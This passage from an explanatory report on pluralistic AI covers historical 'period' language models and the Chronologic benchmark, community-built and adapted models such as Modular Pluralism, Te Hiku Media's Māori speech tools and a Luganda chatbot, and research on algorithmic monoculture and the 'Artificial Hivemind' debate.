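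Each question comes with a description of who is answering. One question is how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and historian, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so a model can't identify the right answer just by its old-fashioned style.

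The first way of scoring measures how likely a model finds the authentic answer compared with the wrong ones. If p is the probability that a model gives an option, and t is 1 for an authentic answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = average of (p − t)².

Lower is better. The table also shows how often each model gave the authentic answer the highest probability.

| Model | Brier score | Filling gaps in a text | Composing a passage | Knowledge and inference |
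|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 0.1574 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, tuned | 0.1593 | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| talkie's modern twin | 0.1627 | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 0.1601 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unmodified | 0.1628 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |

Talkie beat its twin in every column, which is good evidence that reading old text helps, since the two models differ in little else. The Brier scores are close together and none of them is impressive. The number of options varies, but with one authentic answer and four wrong ones, a model that gave each option 20% would score

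(0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.16.

Talkie did only slightly better than that. It often ranked the authentic answer first, but presumably didn't give it much more probability than the others. Underwood and colleagues accept that no model yet scores well enough on this measure to support historical research.

### Why GPT-5.6 wins when models write their own answers

The second scoring method lets models write freely. For simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether an answer was at least as good as the authentic one. For harder ones, including all the writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with several authentic and wrong answers. The researchers converted the results into a score on which an authentic answer averages 90. A separate model measured date fidelity, or how well the style fitted the requested year. All the scores run from 0 to 100.

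| Model | Filling gaps | Writing tasks | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

GPT-5.6's writing score is 38.8 points higher than talkie's. The researchers estimate that every 10-point gap between two models adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer, so a reader would choose GPT-5.6's answer over talkie's about 69% of the time. Talkie's lead over GPT-4o is too small to be significant. To check the automatic judge, six people compared pairs of answers to 90 questions. They agreed with its ranking 69% of the time, about as often as they agreed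 with each other.

The two rankings differ because they measure different abilities. To do well on likelihood, a model has to assign high probability to the language of the period, word by word. An 1888 medical textbook explains the circulation of blood with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model's version begins "The primary driver of blood flow". All of those words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. Such phrases are common in web text, so a model trained on it may give the modern sentence a higher probability than the authentic one. This is how some modern models scored below chance.

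A model writing freely needs to produce only one suitable answer, and a reasoning model can work towards it in steps, but its ordinary word probabilities can remain thoroughly modern. The opinion surveys showed a similar difference between next-word probabilities and stated percentages.

Talkie has the opposite difficulty. Writing an answer requires it to follow instructions, which its improvised post-training taught it to do only moderately well. The tuned version gave the authentic missing text the highest probability in 37.4% of the gap-filling questions, but scored only 6.3 when it had to write the text itself.

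The result also doesn't establish that modern text is a better basis for imitating the past. Underwood and colleagues don't report free-writing scores for talkie's twin, which would have isolated the effect of the training text, and GPT-5.6 differs from talkie in much more than its training text. GPT-5.6 is the better choice for a student who wants a conversation with a plausible Victorian, but a researcher who wants to know how acceptable a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book was in different decades needs a model with realistic probabilities.

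### Hindsight and the "fusion of horizons"

General models use the historical context they receive. When the researchers kept the questions the same but gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions of who was answering, its score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. But even the best models exaggerate. They put "thees" and "thous" into dialogue where nobody would have used them, and make female characters too pious. Underwood said in a University of Illinois announcement (2026) that a model told to talk like a Victorian will use elaborate syntax and discuss propriety, which most people in the nineteenth century didn't do most of the time.

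Hindsight is harder to spot than odd vocabulary. One question was what an American army engineer would have written in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace the older smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o replied that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". An engineer in 1861 could not have been so sure that it would mature. The answer lost to two of the wrong answers and scored about 16 out of 100.

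Underwood and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the first convincing historical chatbots will come from models that reflect on what they have learned, rather than from models trained without information about later events. They cite the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that historical understanding comes from a "fusion of horizons", in which the interpreter's world and the past world meet and their differences become visible, rather than from recovering an untouched past. Their 2025 paper had already applied this idea to chatbots, pointing out that there is no authentic conversation between a person of 1914 and a questioner from our century. A period model therefore has to learn how to hold such a conversation from a present-day source, as talkie did from Claude.

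Some evidence supports this view. When reasoning models had to choose between an authentic answer and a poor one they had written, they picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time. A model that can recognise its own pastiche might learn to avoid it. Scores on the writing tasks have also risen quickly, from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026, probably without any developer working specifically on historical prose.

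Gadamer's argument concerns interpretation, but some uses of a period model depend on its lack of later knowledge. Suppose a historian wants to know whether people could have foreseen the First World War from what was in print by 1913. A model trained on texts about the war can't settle this, even if it is told to ignore them, because any apparent foresight may come from those texts. For this purpose, even a clumsy period model is more useful than GPT-5.6, as long as its training data includes nothing from after 1913.

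### Whose past is in the archive?

Even a period model like talkie pools the writing of people who lived generations apart and disagreed with one another, and it doesn't reliably answer as somebody living in 1930. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking 100 copies of talkie what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. When he asked about the American president, one reply gave Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, and another gave James Buchanan, with Lincoln as his expected successor.

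Breen thinks the post-training texts gave talkie its Victorian manner, since one of the etiquette manuals dates from 1859. Yet in Chronologic's tests, when the tuned talkie was prompted for a particular year, its prose read on average as 12.6 years too recent. This is compatible with Breen's view, which concerns how the model writes by default. Underwood and colleagues suggest that talkie's training text contains more from the later decades, when publishers produced more books, so the model also draws on habits from the 1900s when asked for the 1840s.

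The earlier arithmetic about groups A and B applies here too. Suppose British officials wrote 95% of the passages on Indian schools in a period corpus and Indian nationalists wrote 5%. A cue would have to be 19 times as likely in the nationalists' writing as in the officials' to give even odds that a passage came from Basu's side. Removing everything written after 1930 doesn't change those shares.

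Most people of the period published nothing. When Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, the personas they described were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and had occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Luo and colleagues' corpus draws on even narrower sources, with 97.7% of its text from books in Harvard's library, and they describe it as centred on the United States and Britain.

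Chronologic can't fully expose this bias, because its authentic answers also come from published writing, including many books from the same Harvard collection. A model could score perfectly and still misrepresent a typical person in 1850. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a test of how well a model represents such a person would be very hard to build. A survey can show that the written record is unrepresentative of a living population, but for 1850 historians have to rely on other surviving evidence.

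Models trained only on old texts also reproduce the prejudices of the people whose writing was published. Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical and methodological distortions in talkie, according to Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). The Hungarian magazine called the model exclusionary, racist and sexist in its headline. A racist answer may accurately reflect what publishers printed in 1900, and a historian of racism would want the model to reproduce it. It becomes a distortion when a user takes it for the view of everyone alive at the time, including the people it insults.

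Other archives could help. Breen suggests post-training a period model on trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants, labourers and thieves gave evidence. He also proposes building simulated villagers and artisans from wills, parish registers and account books. The Old Bailey records make up only 0.07% of Luo and colleagues' corpus, so without extra weight they would barely affect the default answers of a model trained on it. They also record what people said under questioning, as a shorthand writer took it down.

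Training a separate model for each decade would place each one more clearly in time, but each would have little text to train on. If Luo and colleagues divided their corpus equally among its 21 decades, each model would get about 2.6 billion tokens, a hundredth of talkie's training data. Unlike a living community, which can write more about itself, the archive of the 1840s can grow only as libraries scan what has survived. Training a single model on texts labeled with their dates, an option in Underwood's 2021 essay, would avoid dividing the archive.

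Adapting a general model takes far less text. Underwood and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B further on 14.6 million tokens from 119 old books. In the likelihood test, this raised its accuracy at filling gaps from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's 39.5%. But at composing passages, where the writer's social position matters most, it reached 14.9%, compared with talkie's 24.9%. The adapted model also kept whatever Qwen had already learned about the twentieth and twenty-first centuries.

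## What happens when a community trains or adapts its own model?

A living community that wants its own model has the same choice as the makers of period models. It can train one from scratch, or build on a general model and accept some of that model's tendencies. The choice affects how much text and money the community needs, how much of the general model's outlook remains in its own model's answers, and who can change those answers later.

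### Four degrees of separation

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it learns only from the text its developers give it. In continued pretraining, a developer takes an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and trains it further to predict the next word in the community's text. Fine-tuning trains a model on a smaller set of sample answers or judgments. A developer can also leave the general model unchanged and have it use the outputs of small community models, or modules, before it answers.

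| Design | What it inherits from a general model | What it needs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | No parameters, though often its design and software | All the text the model will ever learn from, and the most computing | Whoever holds the parameters and the text |
| Continued pretraining | Its knowledge and habits, which the new text partly overwrites | Millions of words or more of ordinary writing | Anyone with the parameters, within the licence |
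| Fine-tuning | Nearly everything except the style and content of some answers | Hundreds or thousands of examples, and sometimes only minutes of computing | The same people, or a company's customers on the company's terms |
| Community modules | Each module's own starting model, plus the large model that writes the final answer | Text from every community, and extra computing for every question | A community can retrain its module, but the operator of the large model decides how to use it |

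Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one of the model's grids of parameters, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces it with

W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. This makes the method cheap, but everything the general model learned from other people's writing is still there underneath the correction.

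Adapting a model also requires access to it. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, point out that developers of many popular models don't publish the parameters. In that case, a community can choose a different model or pay the developer to fine-tune a copy, which stays on the developer's computers.

### Learning from Reddit's upvotes

Researchers have often experimented with online forums, which have a name, a large archive and a record of what their members like. For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits, the topic forums that make up Reddit. In each pair, one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, even though it was posted later and had less time to gain them.

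They sorted the forums into five subjects, such as politics and finance, and preference-tuned Llama 2 7B separately for each subject, with the forum's name in front of each question. Each of the five models can answer for any forum on its subject, so this is a form of group-conditioned tuning. Human raters compared the models' answers with those of models tuned without the names, and judged which would get more upvotes in a particular forum. The raters picked the answer from the model tuned with names 46.5% of the time, picked the other answer 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap was much wider for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%.

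Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat each forum as if its members agreed. A model tuned on this data can therefore favor the majority within each forum, just as ordinary preference tuning can favor the majority of all users. The researchers also warn that such models could reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with the rest of their forum.

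*COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate model for each of eight forums, five about politics and three about diet. GPT-4o read batches of 50 comments from each forum on the same topic, then wrote questions meant to divide the forums, along with the answer that each forum's comments supported. Generating the data for all five political forums cost about $2, and fully fine-tuning a copy of Llama 3.1 8B took around three minutes on four high-end chips.

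To test the models, GPT-4o also wrote multiple-choice questions and each forum's supposed answers. The table shows how often Llama's answers matched them.

| Test | Naming the forum in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, topics may overlap with training | 61.6% | 60.2% | 63.0% |
| Politics, new topics | 54.9% | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| Diet, topics may overlap with training | 65.8% | 69.2% | 67.8% |
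| Diet, new topics | 58.9% | 61.3% | 60.3% |

Fine-tuning did about as well as naming the forum in the prompt, which requires no training. The scores may also overstate how well the fine-tuned models did, because GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test answers. A model could do well by learning how GPT-4o summarises a forum, although He and colleagues had people check the test answers. Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage for a group that has no name to put in a prompt, such as a loose network of people who repost one another.

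### How Modular Pluralism combines community models

Feng and colleagues proposed the modular design in 2024. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), they wanted to improve commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, and to make it possible to fill a gap later by adding one more module. Their system works as follows:

1. The developers collect text for each community. The standard version has six collections, from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets and from left-wing, centrist and right-wing social media.
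2. They fine-tune a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each collection, using LoRA.
3. When a user asks a question, the modules write comments on it.
4. A larger model, such as ChatGPT, reads the comments and produces the final answer.

The last step depends on which kind of pluralism the developers want. For Overton pluralism, the large model summarises all the comments in one reply. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested value or group and answers on that basis. For distributional pluralism, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each possible answer. The system then averages these probabilities:

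d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the large model's spread of answers after reading module i's comment and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. Suppose three communities make up 30%, 30% and 40% of a country, and the large model gives yes a probability of 80%, 30% and 50% after reading their modules' comments. The combined probability is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.53.

The modules helped on all three aims. In one test, ChatGPT had to judge whether a given value, such as autonomy, supports an action, opposes it or could go either way. It was right 60.0% of the time alone, 65.9% when prompted for diverse perspectives, and 73.0% with the modules. Its accuracy in picking an American demographic group's most common answer rose less, from 53.1% to 56.4%. On international opinion questions, the distance between its distribution of answers and the real one fell from 0.435 to 0.316.

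The improvement on the international questions was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%. With the base version of Llama 2 13B, the modules made the Nigerian results worse, raising the distance from 0.274 to 0.296. This is unsurprising, since the modules had learned mostly from American and Western sources. When Feng and colleagues added a module for African culture, the distance for Nigeria and Kenya fell by an average of 6.7% and results for unrelated countries held steady, but this one module represented all of Africa.

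The large model also has a lot of influence over the final answer. On average, the answer reflected only 51.2% of the modules' comments, and 33.8% of its sentences contained nothing from any module. A community could therefore control its module's comments without controlling the final answer.

### Does each module represent its community?

In October 2026, Jo objected that the design relies on a strong assumption that is difficult to test: that each module represents its population well. Feng and colleagues suggest weighting the modules by figures such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but the modules learn from newspapers and Reddit. Even with accurate weights, the system may fill Republican voters' share with the opinions of right-wing journalists. Jo's own method, which trains one model directly on survey results, avoids this problem but works only for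 groups that somebody has surveyed.

The modules also need something relevant to contribute. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same modules on health questions, where religion, culture and personal values often lead people to different conclusions. With ChatGPT as the large model, the modular system's answers covered 18.1% of the relevant values, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT alone and 32.2% for ChatGPT when the prompt asked for diverse views. That kind of prompt did better than the modules for all eight post-trained models and for six of the eight untuned ones.

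In one example, a person with a single kidney considers donating it. The prompted model mentioned cultural and religious beliefs, while the modular system mostly advised the person to consult professionals. The modules did better at matching the distribution of answers within a population, and were sometimes the best method for that task. But Shetty and colleagues conclude that the modules' comments don't cover the range of reasonable views on health.

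Several later systems dropped the separately trained modules. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) replaces them with personas that another model generates. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several views, because running many models for each question is slow and complicated. The more accurate demographic method of Wu, Chen and colleagues also uses no community models. The modular design still lets a community improve its own module without retraining the rest, but in Feng's experiments the researchers built every module themselves.

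### Dedicated models against general ones

General models predict the preferences of small communities poorly. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 general models a subreddit's profile, a post and about four replies, and asked which reply the subreddit would like best. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models did much worse on subreddits with few subscribers. They did better when given real conversations from the subreddit instead of a summary of its values, so a community's own words contain useful information that a summary leaves out.

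A dedicated model doesn't automatically close that gap. None of the three local models discussed earlier beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash at predicting survey answers, but they were small and weren't built for surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) provides a fairer test, from November, of a model built for this task.

Imam fine-tuned an open model with a few tens of billions of parameters on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries. Each result gives one group's answers to one question, such as Danish women's answers to a question about immigration. The model receives the national result and predicts how the group's answers differ from it. Imam measured error as Meister's team did for stated percentages, so an error of 5% means the prediction puts 5% of the group's answers under the wrong option.

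Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 received the same information as the dedicated model, including the national result. The test used 400 group results from newly released waves of surveys whose earlier waves the dedicated model had trained on. The three models were statistically tied, with an error of 6.1% for the dedicated model, 6.2% for Opus 5 and 6.1% for Opus 5.5. When a group differed from the country as a whole, the dedicated model got the direction right 84.3% of the time. The Claude models scored between 79.3% and 82.9%, but they often repeated the national figure, which counted as half right. When they predicted a difference, they were as good as the dedicated model at getting its direction right.

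The dedicated model was less accurate than the Claude models on new questions, with an error of 4.7% compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. It was also less accurate on results from surveys carried out after the release of the open model it was built on. Most of those questions were repeats, so a group's answer could also be estimated by taking the new national result and adding the group's difference from the national result last time. This simple rule had an error of 4.1%, compared with 4.6% for the dedicated model and 3.7% to 3.9% for the Claude models.

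Specialised training let a fairly small model match much larger ones on familiar material, but the larger models did better elsewhere because of their broader knowledge. The dedicated model can run on a single 32-gigabyte graphics chip, so a city government could use it without sending data to an outside company. But it is not a community model in any political sense. Imam founded the company that develops it and has released neither the model nor the list of its sources, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the results exactly.

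### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

The best-known community project works on speech rather than opinions. It is run by Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five iwi (Māori tribes), according to RNZ, the national public broadcaster. Te Hiku Media has built software that transcribes te reo Māori (the Māori language), gives feedback on pronunciation and reads text aloud.

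Transcription software is trained on recordings with matching text, so Te Hiku asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and produced over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Te Hiku's archive, which goes back more than 30 years, also holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speakers. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership of their recordings. A "kaitiakitanga" (guardianship) licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance.

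Scoop (2024) reported that the tools were 92% accurate and called them the best in the world. This single figure covers three different tasks, so it is hard to compare with other systems. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said the main problem with the large technology companies' tools was that no proficient Māori speakers helped make them.

This independence has limits, because Te Hiku uses NVIDIA's software toolkit, which comes with pretrained models, and has relied on public money. The government awarded it NZ$13 million in 2019 for a language platform called Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The funding runs for seven years from 2020, so it is nearly over. The platform is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

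Speech tools can sometimes be built with much less data. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a separate synthetic voice that two researchers, Keegan and Eng, built from less than eight hours of good recordings, although the usual advice is to have hundreds. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, which is good by current standards, and it can run offline.

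These results don't show whether a model would express Māori views, because transcribing an argument about land rights accurately doesn't require taking a position on it. But a community that wants its own language model will need a large body of its members' speech in written form, and accurate transcription can produce this from recordings.

### A Luganda model trained from scratch

Luganda has more than 10 million speakers in and around Uganda. In Kambale and Sankara (2026), in *Pearl-Chat*, the two developers describe a small Luganda chatbot that they trained from nothing and released openly. It has about 8.5 million parameters and learned from roughly 3.3 million tokens. (The period model talkie had nearly 80,000 times as many.)

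Training their own model let Pearl-Chat's developers choose how to divide words into tokens. General models mostly learn this from English and other widely used languages, so they break Luganda words into many fragments. A single Luganda word can hold a whole clause, such as *obunaabayamba*, which means "that will help them". On a ten-word test sentence, Pearl-Chat needed 16 tokens, GPT-4o's tokenizer 32 and Llama 3's 34. At those rates, Pearl-Chat's limit of 256 tokens holds about 160 Luganda words, but would hold only about 75 with Llama 3's tokenizer. Users of commercial models also usually pay by the token, so the same request costs more in Luganda than in English.

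The training text is a bigger problem. About 1.6 million of the tokens, or 49%, came from the Bible. Another 38% came from a collection of matching Luganda and English sentences, and only 1% came from conversations. Kambale and Sankara's chatbot inherited no parameters from an American model, but about half of its training text was a translation of an ancient text from another part of the world. Training from scratch removes the general model's influence, but it doesn't guarantee that the new model will represent the community's own views.

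The reported performance is also hard to interpret. Pearl-Chat scored 0.98 out of 1 for how closely its answers to held-out questions matched the expected wording. But there were only six questions, and such a close match suggests that they resembled the short greetings and general-knowledge exchanges in its training data. The project shows that a small team can build a working Luganda model, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar request.

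### Why sharing a model with other languages helps and hurts

Training a shared model on one language can improve its performance in another, because the model stores some grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning in a common form. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and it can help languages with little text. When a Luganda speaker asks how vaccines work, a shared model can use what it learned about vaccines from English text. A model trained only on 3.3 million tokens of Luganda can't answer unless that text includes the explanation.

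But the languages also compete for a limited number of parameters. Suppose Luganda makes up 0.01% of a shared model's training text and English makes up half. Lowering the loss on Luganda by 1 reduces the average loss by 0.0001, and so does lowering the loss on English by just 0.0002. If the model lacks room for both, training will usually favour the small improvement in English. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) calls this capacity dilution. Models that cover over a hundred languages often miss the nuances of smaller ones until developers give them intensive further training in those languages.

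The main technical argument for continued pretraining is that the community keeps the benefits of transfer while giving its own language more weight. But Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, warn that later training can erode the shared patterns a small language depends on, and may harm that language faster than a large one. The patterns that transfer may also include judgments, so a model could answer a question about inheritance in perfect Luganda but base its answer on American legal assumptions.

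Few communities face this trade-off yet. Regional language models cover only 20 of Africa's 2,144 languages, by Marivate's count. GPT-4o, now an old model, averaged 59% on a benchmark of 64 African languages, which were among the better-resourced ones.

A community can collect more data, but doing so is expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write a model's training text, even at modest wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Large developers avoid most of this cost by using text that is already on the web. A community whose language is rarely written online can't do this, so it may turn to text that other models generate.

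AI-generated text can do more damage to a small language. Suppose AI systems produce a million pages in each of two languages, one with 99 million human-written pages and the other with 1 million. The first language's web is then 1% synthetic and the second's is 50%. Models trained on the output of earlier models tend to lose rare expressions and opinions first. In one theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues cite, cutting the loss to a tenth takes ten times as much data if people wrote all of it, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. They accept that this may be too pessimistic.

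Communities also need evaluators who know the language and culture well enough to judge whether a chatbot's answers are fluent, accurate and culturally appropriate. For many languages, such evaluators are very scarce. This is one reason Masakhane, a network founded by African researchers, tries to involve native speakers at every stage of a project, from collecting text to testing. Teleki and colleagues name Masakhane alongside Te Hiku as an alternative to models owned by a few companies.

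African researchers have also written data licences that let communities keep control of their language material, though who may sign one on a community's behalf is disputed. Marivate acknowledges that these arrangements take time and trust, which slows data collection. Te Hiku gathered 300 hours of speech in ten days, but it had already been a Māori broadcaster for decades. Outside researchers with the same licence but no such history would probably need much longer.

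## Do more models mean more perspectives?

Communities can train separate models and still get similar answers. Many would adapt one of a few open models, and some would have a commercial chatbot write their training examples, as He and colleagues did with GPT-4o for all eight of their forum models. A new model adds a perspective only if its data, base model or tuning makes its answers differ from those of existing models.

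### When two systems fail the same people

Suppose two employers use software to screen applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. If the mistakes are independent, both employers reject

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

of good applicants. If they use the same program, both reject the same 10%. The screening is no less accurate than before, but ten times as many good applicants have nowhere left to apply.

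Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that it can hurt the employers too, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Firms that use the algorithm get identical lists, while recruiters make theirs independently.

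Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. The algorithm puts the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time and a recruiter does so 60% of the time. When either misses this person, it puts them last. With two recruiters, the chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding applicant is

1 − 0.4² = 84%,

but with a shared algorithm it is only 80%, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. Yet each firm improves its own chances by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Against a rival with a recruiter, its chance rises from 42% to 56%, and against a rival with the algorithm, from 36% to 40%. So both firms adopt it and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

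The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But even when the average loss is small, the people whom every firm overlooks can be severely harmed.

The same arithmetic applies to perspectives if we count omitting a reasonable view as a failure. Suppose each of five chatbots leaves a certain view out of half its answers. If they do so independently, a user who asks all five will miss the view about 3% of the time. If they all leave it out of the same answers, the user will miss it 50% of the time, however many of the five they ask. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) extends this concern to the meaning of words. If every model took "family" to mean parents and their children, users might never learn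 that the word has a wider meaning elsewhere.

### Which shared parts make models alike?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that merely share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They measured the overlap in failures as

overlap = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates.

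For the two employers, this is 1 with independent mistakes and 10 with the same program.

They first tested the effect of sharing training data, using census and credit records. Classifiers trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate samples of the same population, although the two sets of classifiers were almost equally accurate. In the census data, the overlap in failures was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups would have missed much of it.

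Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on overlap. Image classifiers adapted from CLIP overlapped less than classifiers trained from scratch on a collection of celebrity photographs. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's broader training kept its classifiers from learning the quirks of the smaller collection. With the language model RoBERTa, overlap was greatest when the developers left all its parameters unchanged, but a method that changed less than 0.1% of them produced no more overlap than changing them all.

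These were small classifiers, so they provide only indirect evidence about chatbots, but they suggest that the number of parameters a community changes is a poor measure of how distinctive its model will be. A small adjustment such as LoRA could make a model distinctive enough, while training from scratch on a narrow collection might not.

### How much agreement is too much?

Two models can agree often without sharing any habits. Suppose each gets 80% of a test's questions right. If their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on

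0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the others right. Then they would match on

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 76%

of the questions, even if they were independent on the hard ones. A researcher who ignored difficulty would see eight points of suspicious agreement where there was none.

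In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two earlier studies, allowing for question difficulty. One dataset covered 72 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The adjustment greatly reduced the models' excess agreement, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

However, the correction can hide real monoculture. Researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' excess agreement almost disappeared, then returned as they added other developers' models. They couldn't determine whether the 72 models were independent or so similar that the method couldn't detect their similarity.

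For questions with no correct answer, how often people agree with each other is a better baseline than difficulty.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its re-evaluation

The best-known evidence that chatbots think alike comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers then converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of answers by

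similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the two embeddings. Answers with the same embedding score 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some even shared wording, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases. In Jiang and colleagues' main illustration, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. The researchers warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

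Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed much of this in September. They collected 9,000 metaphors about 12 topics from 15 models. The two-cluster picture came from a two-dimensional projection, and in the new data such a projection preserved only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers. Three standard clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. Time was also one of the least varied topics, so it made the models look more alike than most topics would have.

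The baseline was a more serious problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score far above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one answer describing time as a river and the other as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold.

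But some of the effect remained. In a test that Jiang and colleagues designed to encourage variety, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Each pair came from the same model, so this is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models give similar answers.

The metaphors are better evidence of agreement between models. Claude Fable 5 read the new answers about time and listed what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. In the original researchers' data from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. So the models' answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare alternatives, rather than two main ideas.

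People may like the river comparison as much as models do, since it goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from people online to find out, but dropped them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the clusters only as prominent regions of the projection, and presents the similarity of unrelated answers as a guide to interpreting similarity scores rather than a matched baseline.

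### Comparing models with people

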